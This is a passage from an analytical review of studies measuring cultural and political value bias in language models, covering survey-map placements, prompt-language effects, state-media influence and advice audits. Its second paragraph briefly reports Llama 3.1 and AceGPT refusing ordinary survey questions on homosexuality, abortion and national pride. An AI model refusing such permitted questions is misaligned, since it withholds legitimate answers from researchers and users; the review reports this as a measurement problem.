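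In Nguyen and Ahmad's study, a change of tone moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 map units, about the same as GPT-4o's average distance from a country in Tao and colleagues' results. The units may not match exactly, because Nguyen and Ahmad built their map from national averages and Tao and colleagues built theirs from individual answers. Tao and colleagues averaged results over ten openings to reduce the effect of wording, but all ten had the same neutral tone, so the average could not reveal the effect of tone.

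Two models could not be placed on the map because they refused to answer some questions. Llama 3.1 refused those on homosexuality and abortion, and AceGPT, a model for Arabic speakers, refused the one on national pride. Safety training may encourage such refusals, which would leave the comparison without the questions on which cultures differ most.

The 42% ratio compares noise with the differences between models, not between countries. If all 12 models gave nearly the same Western answer, the denominator would be tiny and the ratio could be high, even though every model was clearly far from Jordan. The ratio is therefore strong evidence against ranking models by their positions, but weak evidence against a shared Western tilt.

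### What survives

The same tilt appeared in Nguyen and Ahmad's study, where all ten models they could place, including four from Chinese developers, landed in the self-expression half of the map. The models' average position, (2.97, 0.59), was close to the GPT position that Nguyen and Ahmad took from the earlier study, (3.35, 0.50). The results from Wedgwood and colleagues also fit this pattern, since naming a Western country left little to correct in the models' answers to a much longer list of questions.

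But the ten models are widely scattered. Their horizontal positions range from 0.88 to 6.05 and their vertical positions from −1.72 to 3.96, so the average is close to the earlier figure partly because high and low values cancel out. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini are about 3.0 units apart, even though the same company made both. Noise alone does not explain this gap, because GPT-4o-mini was one of the steadiest models in the study. The evidence supports the claim that models lean towards self-expression values, but not claims that match a particular model to a particular country, such as Finland or the Netherlands.

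The cause of the tilt is also uncertain. Tao and colleagues suggested the English prompts, the training text or the values of the American developers. Nguyen and Ahmad think the survey itself may produce the tilt, since Chinese-made models show it too, but their questions were all in English. The tilt may also arise because developers train models to be pleasant. Cheerful, trusting and tolerant answers move a model's point towards self-expression, so an agreeable model might look Scandinavian even if nobody intended it to reflect any particular country.

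### From survey answers to summaries

Tao and colleagues note that people's survey answers are related to their behaviour, but warn against assuming the same of models. Some researchers have replaced survey questions with scenarios that are closer to real use. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) calculates models' map positions from the choices they make in such scenarios.

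*GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) gave 20 models 224 scenarios, each with two defensible choices. The models chose the more secular or freedom-minded option 67% of the time as advisers, 57% when acting for someone and 80% when judging another person's behaviour. Each role had its own scenarios, which could account for some of the difference. The models' ranking was more consistent across roles than chance would produce, although one model moved from 19th place to 4th on one axis.

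Even the overall percentages may be too high. The secular or freedom-minded option was listed second in at least 129 of the scenarios, and the main test never changed the order. A model that tended to pick the second option would therefore appear to hold secular or freedom-minded values.

Didenko and colleagues also review studies that compare a model's stated values with its other behaviour. One found correlations below 0.3 between the values that models expressed and their choices in a donation task, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. Another study, STONIC, compared models' answers to a values questionnaire with their free-text responses to situations and found a median correlation of 0.04. STONIC used different values from the map, so its result may not apply exactly, but it gives little reason to expect that survey answers predict what a model writes.

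No published study appears to have measured both survey answers and value drift in summaries in the same models. Researchers would therefore be assuming, without direct evidence, that a model near Finland on the map will make a Jordanian text sound more Finnish. This could easily be wrong, because a model works from a source text when it summarizes but not when it answers a survey question. A model with strongly secular survey answers might summarize a sermon faithfully. One with average answers might still put personal choice ahead of duty in a summary because that order makes a smoother sentence.

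Researchers could test the link by placing 20 models on the map and having each summarize paired texts like those described earlier, which differ mainly in the value they put first. With only 20 models, a correlation would have to be at least 0.44 to pass the usual test of significance, and models from the same company would not be fully independent.

An experiment within a single model would be more informative. Researchers could take a country prompt that greatly changes the model's survey answers, as the Jordan prompt did for GPT-4o, and have the model summarize the same texts with and without it. If only the survey answers changed, the model's position on the map would be a poor guide to how it summarizes.

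## Recommendations in English and in Chinese

Tao and colleagues suggested that the GPT models' survey answers may have looked Western partly because the prompts were in English. If so, a model would likely express different values when prompted in another language, and two customers who ask for the same advice, one in English and one in Chinese, might get different recommendations.

*Cultural tendencies in generative AI* (Lu, Song and Zhang, 2025), published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, reported such a difference. The researchers gave the same psychological tests in English and Chinese to GPT-4 and to ERNIE 3.5, a model from the Chinese company Baidu. Each model took each test 100 times per language, in a new conversation each time.

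### Circles, cigarettes and insurance

Four of the tests measure social orientation, or how much weight people give to their own goals compared with those of their group. Psychologists describe Americans as typically independent and Chinese people as typically interdependent. In three of these tests, the models rated statements such as "I respect decisions made by my group," an example given in MIT Sloan's *Generative AI isn’t culturally neutral, research finds*. In the fourth, the models chose a pair of circles to represent a person's relationship with relatives, friends or colleagues, with options ranging from separate circles to almost complete overlap. Both models gave more interdependent ratings and chose circles with more overlap in Chinese than in English.

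Asking the model to choose between pictures of circles avoids a weakness in the ratings. Agreeing with a statement like the one above counts as interdependent, so a model that simply agreed with more statements in Chinese would appear to value the group more.

The other three tests measure cognitive style. An analytic thinker considers things apart from their surroundings and relies on formal logic, while a holistic thinker gives more weight to context and experience. These tests provide less evidence about cultural value bias because they measure how someone reasons rather than what they believe about how to live.

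Dolan (2026), in *A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly differently*, describes one item, the argument that cigarettes are healthy because everything made of plants is healthy and cigarettes are made of plants. The conclusion is false, but it follows from the premises. The models accepted the argument more often in English than in Chinese. Accepting it counts as analytic and rejecting it as holistic. The more frequent rejections in Chinese could also mean that the models were worse at formal logic in Chinese, or that the translated question sounded more like "Is this true?" than "Does this follow?"

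In Chinese, the models also explained people's behaviour more by their circumstances and less by their personality than in English. They rated it more likely that two kindergarteners who fight would become lovers as adults. Psychologists treat expecting this kind of change as a sign of holistic thinking.

Zhang and Lu told Dolan that the effects were "medium to large by behavioral science standards". Psychologists usually measure such effects with Cohen's d:

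d = difference between the two average answers ÷ standard deviation of the answers

By convention, an effect size of 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. For effects in that range, a randomly chosen Chinese answer would be more interdependent than a randomly chosen English one about 64% to 71% of the time.

The team then asked GPT which of two slogans an insurance company should choose, "Your future, your peace of mind. Our insurance" or "Your family's future, your promise. Our insurance." GPT leaned towards the first in English and the second in Chinese. The team found the same pattern with other products, including toothbrushes.

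This is the study's most useful result for decision support, because the output is a recommendation that a company might follow. We can also interpret it without deciding whether a model can have a social orientation. However, the two slogans may not be equally good advertising in both languages. "Your family's future, your promise" is slightly awkward English, and a model might avoid it for that reason. The use of several products makes this explanation less likely, but native speakers would need to rate how natural each slogan sounds to rule it out.

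### A challenge with eight models

Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, argued that the findings depend on the particular models and test items. The original tests had only 4 to 12 items each, and two models cannot represent American and Chinese models in general. Sun and Wang also objected that Lu and colleagues had not released their items or prompts, and that the models might have seen the published scales in training.

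The small number of items is the most serious of these objections. A hundred runs of a four-item test show how consistently a model answers those four items, but not how it would answer others. According to Sun and Wang, the original study also used a temperature of 0. In that case, the answers would hardly vary, so most of the 100 runs would add little information.

Sun and Wang also object to giving machines scales designed for people, because a collectivism scale assumes that the respondent has a self. That is a good reason not to say GPT has a Chinese self and an American one, but Zhang and Lu told Dolan that they do not think models possess culture as humans do. The objection also has little force against the slogan results, because a company that gets different advice in Chinese has a practical problem whether or not the model has a self.

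Sun and Wang then ran their own tests on eight models, four American and four Chinese, with 30 to 60 items in each main experiment. The table shows how much higher or lower the scores were in Chinese than in English.

| Experiment | Items per language | Average change in Chinese, all models | Models with a significant change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a situation will improve (0 to 1) | 60 | +0.005 | DeepSeek +0.025, Qwen +0.015 |
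| Causes of behaviour (1 to 7) | 30 | +0.023 | Qwen +0.567, GPT −0.183, ERNIE −0.175 |
| Logical arguments (yes or no) | 30 | 0 | None |
| Future of a relationship (1 to 7) | 30 | −0.004 | GPT +0.23, Kimi −0.30 |

The averages are close to zero, partly because some models moved in opposite directions. Seven of about 30 comparisons were significant, while chance alone would produce one or two. Language therefore seems to affect some models on some tasks, but not in a consistent direction. Claude, Gemini and Grok showed no significant change in any of the four experiments.

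In the first experiment, wording affected the scores far more than language did. Adding a sentence saying that people often grow and change raised the scores by 0.165, more than 30 times the average effect of switching to Chinese.

### Problems with the reply

Sun and Wang did not have the original test items, so they wrote new ones and could not repeat the tests exactly. They also used newer versions of GPT and ERNIE. Both studies could be right if GPT-4 had a strong language effect in 2023 and GPT-4.1 did not.

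The study's instructions may also have suppressed the effect. The sample prompt tells the model not to assume anything about cultural background and to give a neutral rating if the scenario lacks detail, which leaves a model that follows it little room to show a cultural default. The instructions also required a reason for every answer, and Khan and colleagues found that having to explain a choice can change a model's cultural preferences.

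The experiment on the causes of behaviour has a worse problem, because Sun and Wang told the models to answer as an "average Chinese person" in both languages. Lu and colleagues had found that a similar instruction made GPT's English answers resemble its Chinese ones. Sun and Wang's instruction could therefore have removed the difference they were looking for.

The scoring of that experiment may also have hidden a difference. Each scenario came with four statements, and the reported p-values fit an analysis that treated all 120 ratings as one set. Suppose a model rates explanations for a man's lateness. In English it gives laziness 6 and traffic 4, and in Chinese it gives laziness 4 and traffic 6. The average is 5 in both languages, although the favored explanation has changed from his personality to his circumstances. Sun and Wang's average would miss this change unless they reversed the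 scores for one type of statement, which the paper does not describe.

Their first experiment is supposed to replace the three rating scales on social orientation, but its sample question asks whether two people in conflict will get on better in future. That question is much closer to the original test about change than to one about the self and the group. They used circles in a small additional test, where only ERNIE's answers differed by language. They did not repeat the slogan test.

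Sun and Wang therefore show that a Chinese prompt does not reliably make current models more holistic. They provide much less evidence on whether it makes the models more interdependent, the part of the original study that concerns values.

Sun and Wang sent their criticisms to *Nature Human Behaviour*. They say the journal replied that their paper did not clarify the original study or "fundamentally challenge or criticize its conclusions to the extent we look for". That editorial judgement does not answer the criticisms. Lu and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. In the interview with Dolan, three months after Sun and Wang's paper appeared, Zhang and Lu said they expected similar patterns in other models but advised caution about generalizing from the two versions they had tested.

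### The same shift, large or small

The two sides also disagree about the size of the effect, partly because Cohen's d depends on which answers are used to calculate the standard deviation. In a study of repeated runs, the standard deviation measures how much a model's answers to the same question vary. In a study of many items, it measures how much the answers vary between scenarios, which is usually more.

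In *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o and ERNIE 4.5 a story about an employee who is often late, 100 times in each language. The models' average rating for collective causes rose from 2.93 in English to 3.05 in Chinese on a seven-point scale, a shift of 0.12 points with an effect size (d) of 0.34. In Sun and Wang's experiment on the causes of behaviour, GPT's ratings changed by 0.18 points, also on a seven-point scale, but d was only 0.19 because the answers varied more.

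Lu and colleagues' effect sizes are probably measured relative to the variation between runs, since each test consisted of 100 runs per language. A medium or large effect would then show that the difference between languages is consistent, but that difference may still be only a fraction of a point. A company would learn more from the percentage of recommendations that change with the language.

Hu and colleagues' results also include a misleading average. They asked GPT-4o and ERNIE which two of three things, such as a seagull, the sky and a dog, belong together. Pairing the seagull with the sky is the relational choice, which psychologists associate with East Asia, while pairing it with the dog is a choice by category. The average score for relational choices was almost the same in Chinese (7.10) and English (7.04), and Hu and colleagues report no language effect. But language had a clear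 effect on each model, in opposite directions. GPT-4o's score rose from 7.30 in English to 8.90 in Chinese, as Lu and colleagues would predict, while ERNIE's fell from 6.78 to 5.30.

### Fluency and values

Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, tested whether a model that knows a language better also represents its speakers' values better. They tested three OpenAI models and three sizes of Google's Gemma in English, Danish, Dutch and Portuguese.

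The researchers typically asked a model to imagine surveying ten random people on a topic and to write their answers, without naming a country. They did not ask the models for their own views. Another model labelled each imagined answer as for or against. The researchers then compared the share of imagined answers in favour of each topic with the share among real respondents to the World Values Survey and its European counterpart.

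Alignment is the rank correlation between the two sets of shares. If 90%, 60% and 20% of Danes support three policies, and 70%, 40% and 10% of a model's imagined Danes do, the score is a perfect 1 because the order is the same. The score measures how well a model ranks views by their popularity in a country, even if its percentages are wrong.

The researchers used a regression, which estimates how much each factor contributes when the others stay the same. In words, it is:

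alignment = starting level for the model + effect of self-consistency + effect of language ability

Self-consistency is how closely a model's answers agree when the researchers ask about the same topics again. Language ability is the model's average score on standard tests in a given language. The regression estimates the effect of language ability separately for each language and each family of models.

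For Gemma, better language ability was associated with closer alignment with speakers' values in all four languages. For OpenAI's models, this was true only in English. The relationship was not significant in Danish or Portuguese, and it was negative in Dutch, where models with better Dutch matched speakers' values less well. The best alignment scores were only around 0.4.

With only three models in each family, one unusual model could change these results. Rystrøm and colleagues suggest that language ability may help only until a model understands the question well enough, after which other parts of its training matter more. This would fit the difference between the small Gemma models and OpenAI's larger ones, but six models are too few to test it.

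Self-consistency had the clearest effect, with a coefficient of 0.62. If a model's self-consistency rose by 0.1, its expected alignment would rise by about 0.06. Part of this effect is arithmetic, since answers that change at random cannot closely match any country's answers. A company could therefore mistake a more consistent model for one that better reflects its customers' values.

The tilt towards American values also varied by language. Five of the six models were closer to American values than to local ones in Dutch, three were in Danish, and none were in Portuguese. Danish and Dutch are each spoken mainly in one country, so if using a language leads a model to express its speakers' values, the effect should be easy to see in these two.

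More recent studies also find that the language of a prompt does not reliably predict the values a model expresses. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) repeated part of its test in local languages for 16 societies. The models sometimes distinguished more sharply between societies in those languages, but not consistently more accurately. *Clash of Languages* (2026) compared political answers in 16 languages and found that the gap between two languages could shrink or reverse from one topic to another. Groups of languages with similar answers barely matched a well-known division of the world into civilizations. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) audited advice across ten countries and found that stating the user's country in English had a larger effect than writing in the local language.

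### Answers about the Chinese government

A language can also affect a model's answers because a government controls much of what people publish in it. Waight, Yang and colleagues, in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (*Nature*, 2026), studied this with questions about political leaders and institutions.

Brandon Stewart and his colleagues first searched CulturaX, an open collection of training text, for wording from media that the Chinese state scripts or curates. About 3.1 million Chinese documents matched, or 1.64% of the total, which is 41 times the rate for Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the rate was as high as 24%. The text also comes from outside official sites. Stewart explains in Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026) that the same phrases spread through newspapers, apps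 and reposts until they look like ordinary web text.

To test whether such text can change a model, the team trained an open Llama 2 model further on it. After as few as 6,400 documents, the new version's answers to Chinese political questions were more favourable to the government than the original's nearly 80% of the time. The researchers could not run this experiment on commercial models, so they compared those models' answers in the two languages. Nine people, who did not know which language each answer came from, judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in 75.3% of comparisons.

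The pattern extends beyond China. Across 37 countries, the models' answers in the local language tended to be more favourable to the government where the press was less free. The countries also differ in other ways, so this comparison does not establish the cause, but it is consistent with the training experiment's result.

Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models*, tested whether such differences could come from a tendency to agree with any statement presented. They asked models whether an American commitment to defend Taiwan would do more to preserve stability than to undermine it, then swapped "preserve" and "undermine" and asked again. They scored the two answers in opposite directions, so a model that agreed equally with both would average zero. On seven disputes between the United States and China, all 11 models were more favourable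 to China in Mandarin than in English, by an average of 0.84 points on a scale from −2 to 2. Switching from English to Portuguese moved them only 0.12 points in the same direction, so most of the shift in Mandarin was not a general effect of using a language other than English.

These results concern political judgements rather than cultural values. A model that praises China's leaders in Chinese may reflect what Chinese newspapers were allowed to print rather than what Chinese people believe about family duty or personal choice. A company that uses a model in Chinese could get both family-centred slogans and praise for the government, each from a different source.

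The two influences can overlap, because a government can also promote family duty and social harmony through the media it controls. Chinese text from Taiwan would help separate them, since Beijing does not control the press there. Researchers could repeat the slogan test with Taiwanese vocabulary and characters, along with questions about China's leaders. If the answers praised those leaders less but the preference for family slogans remained, state media would be a less likely source of that preference.

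### What a firm can learn by switching language

A company that gets different recommendations in English and Chinese can tell that its model is sensitive to language, but it still doesn't know which recommendation suits its customers. Lu and colleagues recorded which slogan GPT chose and did not measure which one sold more insurance in China.

Language is also a poor guide to a market's values. Lu Doris Zhang, in MIT Sloan's *Generative AI’s hidden cultural tendencies* (2025), gives the example of Singapore and Malaysia, where many people use English but hold more collectivist values than Americans. A manager in Singapore who asks in English might get advice suited to the United States. MIT Sloan advises companies to use cultural prompting for the target country. This may help, but in Tao and colleagues' tests it made GPT-4o's answers match the values of some places, including Taiwan, less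 closely.

An insurer could vary the language and the market separately to see how each affects its model's recommendations. It would ask about the same slogans in English and Chinese, first for customers in Chicago and then for customers in Shanghai. The invented figures below show how often the model might recommend the family slogan.

| | Question in English | Question in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
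| Customers in Chicago | 20% | 60% |
| Customers in Shanghai | 50% | 90% |

Changing the market raises the figure by 30 points, and adjusting for the market could be good advice. Changing the language raises it by 40 points even though the customers are the same, so the recommendation depends more on the language of the question than on the market. The insurer should test many pairs of slogans and swap their order, since a model may favour whichever comes first. It could then show the same pairs to a sample of customers in Shanghai and compare their choices with the model's.

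## Advice on family and work dilemmas

Two tests compare models' advice on family and work with the values of whole regions or countries. In CCD-Bench, models choose from ten prepared answers, while in a ten-country audit they write their own advice. However, someone who asks a model whether to leave a marriage wants advice for their own situation, and they may disagree with most of their country.

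### One answer for each region

*CCD-Bench* (Rahman and Salam, 2025) gave 17 models 2,182 questions on family, work, education, wellness, science, lifestyle and the arts. Each question came with ten answers, one for each of ten cultural regions from GLOBE, a study of culture and leadership in organizations in 62 societies.

GLOBE scores societies on nine dimensions, such as future orientation (planning ahead) and performance orientation. The scoring guide in *PLURAL* (2026), a dataset for value alignment, links high performance orientation to rewards for individual achievement and low performance orientation to relationships and harmony. Rahman and Salam gave OpenAI's o3 model the scores of all ten regions without naming the regions, and had it write a one-sentence answer to fit each region's scores. A human annotator then checked that each answer would seem reasonable in its region and differed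 in meaning from the other nine.

One example question is "How do you perceive the sharing of responsibilities within the family?" Three invented answers in the same style are "Give each task to whoever does it best," "Let the eldest assign the tasks," and "Divide every task equally between women and men." The model chooses one of ten such answers and explains why. The paper's word "dilemma" describes this question only loosely, because the question asks for an opinion.

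Rahman and Salam rotated the order of the answers to cancel out any preference for a place in the list. With three answers, the orders ABC, BCA and CAB put each answer in each place once, and CCD-Bench does the same with ten. When models chose an Eastern European answer, it was first in the list 15.5% of the time and eighth only 6.4% of the time. Both figures would be about 10% if position had no effect. But every region's answers came first equally often, so order cannot explain the differences between regions.

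| Region the answer was written for | Average share of choices (10% expected by chance) |
|---|---|
| Nordic Europe | 20.2% |
| Germanic Europe | 12.4% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 11.5% |
| Anglo (English-speaking countries) | 11.3% |
| Latin Europe, Latin America, Southern Asia and Confucian Asia | 8.3% each, on average |
| Middle East and North Africa | 5.8% |
| Eastern Europe | 5.6% |

The models' preferences are more accurately described as Nordic than as Western-centric, the term Rahman and Salam use. All 17 models chose the Nordic answer most often, from 16.1% of the time for Cohere's Command R to 30.6% for Claude 4 Sonnet. The rest of the ranking does not place Western regions above all others, since Sub-Saharan Africa is slightly ahead of the English-speaking countries and Eastern Europe is last. If Latin Europe's share was about 8.3%, the four Western regions together received about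 52% of choices instead of the expected 40%. Nordic answers account for 10 of those 12 extra percentage points.

Even the Nordic preference may partly reflect o3's wording. In GLOBE's results, Nordic and Germanic Europe score high on future orientation, while Eastern Europe and the Middle East score low. An answer written to fit a low score for planning ahead may sound like poor advice in any country, including those it is meant to represent. The 17 models' agreement does not rule this out, because they were all given the same wording.

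The models' stated reasons also fit the Western reading badly. The models most often cited in-group collectivism (loyalty to family and close groups), which appeared in 38.2% of explanations. Performance orientation appeared in 37.1% and future orientation in 35.0%, but gender equality appeared in only 5.7% and assertiveness in 5.2%. (The paper's abstract gives less than 3% for the last two, apparently because it counts them as a share of all the reasons mentioned.) Gender equality is one of the values Nordic countries are best known for, so models that favored Nordic values as such would probably have mentioned it more.

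Researchers could separate values from wording by having people from each region write the answers and editors make them similar in length and style. Readers from several regions could also rate how sensible each answer sounds, so that researchers can compare answers of equal quality.

### Advice to people in ten countries

*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, an April 2026 audit by Pruthvinath Jeripity Venkata, is closer to ordinary use because the models write the advice. Its ten dilemmas, each ending with "What should I do?", include an arranged marriage, a husband who wants his wife to give up her career, and an eldest child with a job offer abroad and ageing parents at home.

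Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered each dilemma in three versions for each of nine countries: in the local language, in the local language with a sentence naming the country, and in English with the country named. These versions produced 810 responses. A tenth country, the United States, had only an English version that named no country, which added 30 responses for a total of 840.

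Two other models, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-V3, scored each response from 1 (strongly collectivist, putting the family or group first) to 5 (strongly individualist, putting personal choice first). Their scores had a correlation of 0.58. Jeripity Venkata averaged the two scores and compared the result with answers to the World Values Survey, converted to the same range:

gap = average of the two judges' scores − survey score for that country and dilemma

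A positive gap means the advice scored as more individualist than the country did. The mean gap was +0.76. It was largest for Nigeria, at +1.85, and negative only for Japan, at −0.43.

Splitting each gap into its two parts shows where the gap comes from. The figures below are calculated from the audit's published averages, so some gaps differ from the published ones by a few hundredths.

| Country | Advice score | Survey score | Gap |
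|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 3.91 | 2.05 | +1.86 |
| Russia | 3.96 | 2.76 | +1.20 |
| China | 3.65 | 2.50 | +1.15 |
| Brazil | 4.13 | 3.24 | +0.89 |
| India | 3.04 | 2.22 | +0.82 |
| Germany | 4.22 | 3.51 | +0.71 |
| United States | 4.23 | 3.58 | +0.65 |
| South Korea | 3.87 | 3.34 | +0.53 |
| Mexico | 3.69 | 3.52 | +0.17 |
| Japan | 3.68 | 4.11 | −0.43 |

The advice for Nigeria and Japan scored almost the same, with both scores on the individualist side of the scale. The two countries' survey scores are about two points apart, so nearly all of the reversal comes from the survey. Jeripity Venkata concludes that the models hold an outdated stereotype of Japan as a group-minded society. But the advice for Japan scored about the same as the advice for Mexico, so it is weak evidence of a stereotype about Japan.

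The models' advice did differ for India, where it was close to the middle of the scale. The paper presents India's gap as one of the two largest, but the table shows larger gaps for Russia, China and Brazil.

The judges' instructions named the user's country, which could have led the judges to apply stereotypes. Nigeria provides a check because its local-language version was in English and so identical to the American one. Responses to that version scored 4.17 when the judges' instructions named Nigeria and 4.23 when they named the United States, so the country named in the instructions made little difference. When the user's message named Nigeria, the score fell to about 3.8, so the models did adjust their advice somewhat. A third of the "Nigerian" responses were to messages that gave no sign of where the user lived.

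### The wrong survey questions

The audit matches each dilemma to a survey question by number, but in the World Values Survey questionnaire for the same wave, four of the five numbers belong to questions on other topics.

| Number | Subject according to the audit | Subject in the questionnaire | Dilemmas scored with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q71 | Authority | Confidence in the government | Leaving a degree the parents chose; challenging a manager; questioning a doctor |
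| Q75 | Gender roles | Confidence in universities | A wife's career |
| Q45 | Divorce | Whether greater respect for authority would be good | Arranged marriage; unhappy marriage |
| Q31 | Obedience | Whether men make better business executives | Eldest child abroad; reporting a relative |
| Q6 | Religion | Importance of religion | Seeing a therapist; missing a religious event |

The labels may not be the only mistake, because the data also seem to come from the wrong questions. China has the lowest possible score on "authority" and Mexico the highest. That would be strange for attitudes to authority in general but makes sense for confidence in the government, since Chinese respondents report high trust in their institutions. The American "divorce" score of 2.10 is close to the average for a question about respect for authority. According to IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2024), a page in a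 catalogue of survey data, 55.4% of Americans said greater respect for authority would be a good thing, 31.9% did not mind and 12.1% said it would be bad. Those answers average 2.13 when converted to a five-point scale.

If so, the headline figure of +0.76 does not measure how far the advice departs from local family values. The gap on wives' careers, the largest of any dilemma at +1.85, would compare advice about marriage with trust in universities.

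Some of the audit's results do not depend on the survey. Most of the advice scored well above the midpoint, which suggests a general lean towards personal choice, unless the two judges share that lean. The models also gave more cautious advice about challenging a manager than about disobeying parents or questioning a doctor, so a model may encourage independence at home but deference at work. Faults in the survey question cannot explain this difference, because all three dilemmas use the same question.

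### Can advice and survey answers share a scale?

The two scales would still not be equivalent if the survey asked the right questions. The survey asks about divorce, on a scale from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable). Nigerians averaged 2.68 in 2012, according to IHSN's *World Values Survey 2012, Wave 6* (2021). That converts to 1.75 on the audit's five-point scale. Suppose a model advises an unhappy wife to speak to an elder she trusts, try counselling and leave only if nothing improves. If a judge gave that advice a 3, the gap would be +1.25, yet many Nigerians who think divorce is rarely justifiable might consider it good advice.

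The survey and audit scores measure different things. A survey answer is a judgement about divorce in general, while advice concerns one marriage and usually includes practical steps. People can disapprove of divorce and still help a sister leave her husband. A 3 on the survey is also halfway between two extreme answers, while a 3 in the audit is whatever the judges consider balanced.

Comparing country rankings avoids part of this problem. If models adapt to local values, their advice should be more individualist in countries with more individualist survey answers, whatever the midpoint of each scale means. The audit found correlations of 0.37 to 0.42 for the three models, but with only ten countries, these can't be distinguished from zero. The comparison also depends on using the right survey questions.

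A better comparison would be between the models' advice and people's advice. Researchers could ask several hundred Nigerians what they would tell a friend with the same dilemma, mix their replies with the models', and have judges score them all without knowing who wrote them. Both sets of advice would then be scored on the same scale, and the human replies would also show how much Nigerians disagree with one another.

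### A marriage in Nigeria

Suppose a Nigerian woman tells a model that she has been unhappily married for years. She has young children, her husband wants to stay together for their sake, and both families think divorce is wrong. These details, except for her sex and country, come from one of the audit's dilemmas. If the model matched the majority view in the 2012 survey, it would advise her to stay.

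The practical case for matching is that she has to live with the result. If most people around her condemn divorce, leaving could cost her the help of relatives who look after the children, and advice that ignores this could harm her. The political case is that a foreign company has no mandate to change Nigerian family life, yet its model could do so by steering millions of people in the same direction. A national survey provides a standard that the company did not choose and that outsiders can check. *PLURAL* uses the GLOBE survey this way, counting a model's average distance from a country's scores as the model's error.

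The practical case justifies telling her how her relatives may react, but not telling her that they are right. An adviser who thinks divorce is perfectly acceptable could give her the same warning. The political case is stronger because it concerns which way the advice leans when a model advises millions of people. But it is mainly an argument against imposing the company's values, and a company can avoid doing that without imposing the majority's values.

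One objection is that the national average is a poor guide to the woman's views, because people who ask whether to end a marriage are probably more open to divorce than most. The best reply is that a model given only her country has to assume something about her views, and the Nigerian average is a better starting point than the Nordic one.

That reply works for her general attitudes but less well for a particular decision. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) had more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore complete a values questionnaire and then rank the values that mattered to them in specific situations. Predictions from the questionnaire answers about which of two values a person would rank higher were right about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If people's own general values predict so little, a national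 average is unlikely to do better. Measurement error may explain some of this weak result, because a language model converted the participants' reasons into the questionnaire's categories.

Participants' priorities also depended on the subject. They gave conformity more weight than self-direction on law and social justice (0.20 against 0.15), but on personal life choices they gave self-direction about three times as much weight as conformity (0.36 against 0.12). People in a society with a collectivist reputation may therefore still want to make their own decisions about the personal matters they bring to a model.

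### Minorities and differences within countries

The Nigerian average, like other national averages, also hides disagreement. The standard deviation of the divorce answers was 2.31. If two thirds of people had answered 1 and one third had answered 6, the mean and standard deviation would have been almost the same. The real answers were surely more varied, but a large minority may well think divorce is sometimes justifiable. That minority may also have grown. Ugwu and Odimegwu, using national surveys from 2008 to 2018, report that divorce among married women is rising in Nigeria.

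Supporters of matching can reply that a model should use smaller groups. Nigeria has large Muslim and Christian populations, and couples marry under civil, customary or Islamic law. A model given the woman's religion, region and education could match people more like her.

*People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) provides evidence on how much such details would help, though only for Europe and Israel. Wightman and colleagues put questions from the European Social Survey to ten models and compared the answers with those of 50,116 people in 30 countries. They gave each person a score from 0 to 1 for how closely a model's answers matched that person's own. They then measured how well a person's country, and 15 characteristics such as education, income and religion, predicted that score.

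Country alone explained 7% to 28% of the variation in fit, depending on the model. For every model, that was at least about as much as all 15 characteristics explained together. Country and the characteristics combined explained 28% to 43%. The share explained by country partly supports national matching. When the researchers adjusted the samples so that every country had a similar mix of people, the differences between countries hardly shrank.

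The models' answers fitted Swedes best and Bulgarians worst, a difference of 0.09, or a little under half a step on a five-point question. Across the whole sample, they fitted Protestants better than Muslims by 0.05, and people comfortable with their household income better than those who were struggling by 0.04. A model can therefore suit a country fairly well and still serve its poorer or Muslim residents worse.

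Even the full set of details left more than half of the variation unexplained. Matching smaller groups would help but would still misjudge many people.

Yao and colleagues studied four cultures in East and Southeast Asia and found that groups of different ages, sexes, regions and ethnicities within one culture differed on a values questionnaire nearly as much as whole cultures did (0.31 against 0.35 on average). Cultures might differ more in a worldwide sample.

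### Rights and stereotypes

A majority can also favour something that violates the human rights of the person asking for advice. The United Nations convention on discrimination against women, which Nigeria ratified in 1985, gives women and men the same rights in marriage and when it ends. If most people in a country believed that only a husband may end a marriage, a model that matched their view would advise a wife to give up a right she has under the convention.

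People who want a model's advice to match local values can accept rights as a limit and follow the majority on everything else. Rights do not need majority support to apply, because they protect people from their neighbours as well as from foreigners. They apply even if, as supporters of matching might argue, a government's signature on a treaty does not make its content a local value. But the limit leaves most of the woman's problem unsolved, because she still has to decide whether to use her right to divorce, and a model that respected her rights could favour either choice.

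Matching advice to a user's country also risks stereotyping. When GPT-4o answered as a Finn, its answers moved far from those of real Finns. The best reply to this concern is that ignoring the country does not prevent stereotyping, since a model with a Western default treats every user as a Westerner. Developers could also take a country's majority view from survey data instead of relying on the model to supply it.

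Survey data would correct errors about average local opinion, but the advice would still assume that the woman holds average views. If developers rely on a model's impression of local opinion instead, they may get views that local people do not hold. Yao and colleagues asked participants both what they valued and what they thought their community valued. Models told to answer as community members gave less varied answers than real people did, and those answers were usually closer to what participants thought the community valued than to what they valued themselves. The woman could therefore get advice based on opinions that her neighbours attribute to one another but privately reject.

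### Matching, offering several views and asking

Instead of matching, a model can describe several views or ask the woman about her own. Rahman and Salam favour the first approach, recommending that models set out different options, name the values behind each and let users decide. The invented replies below show the difference.

| Approach | What the model might write to the woman | Main weakness |
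|---|---|---|
| Matching the majority | "Most people would advise you to stay for the children and ask an elder to mediate." | Treats her as an average Nigerian |
| Offering several views | "Some would put keeping the family together first. Others would put your wellbeing first. Here is what each would suggest." | The model still chooses and words the views |
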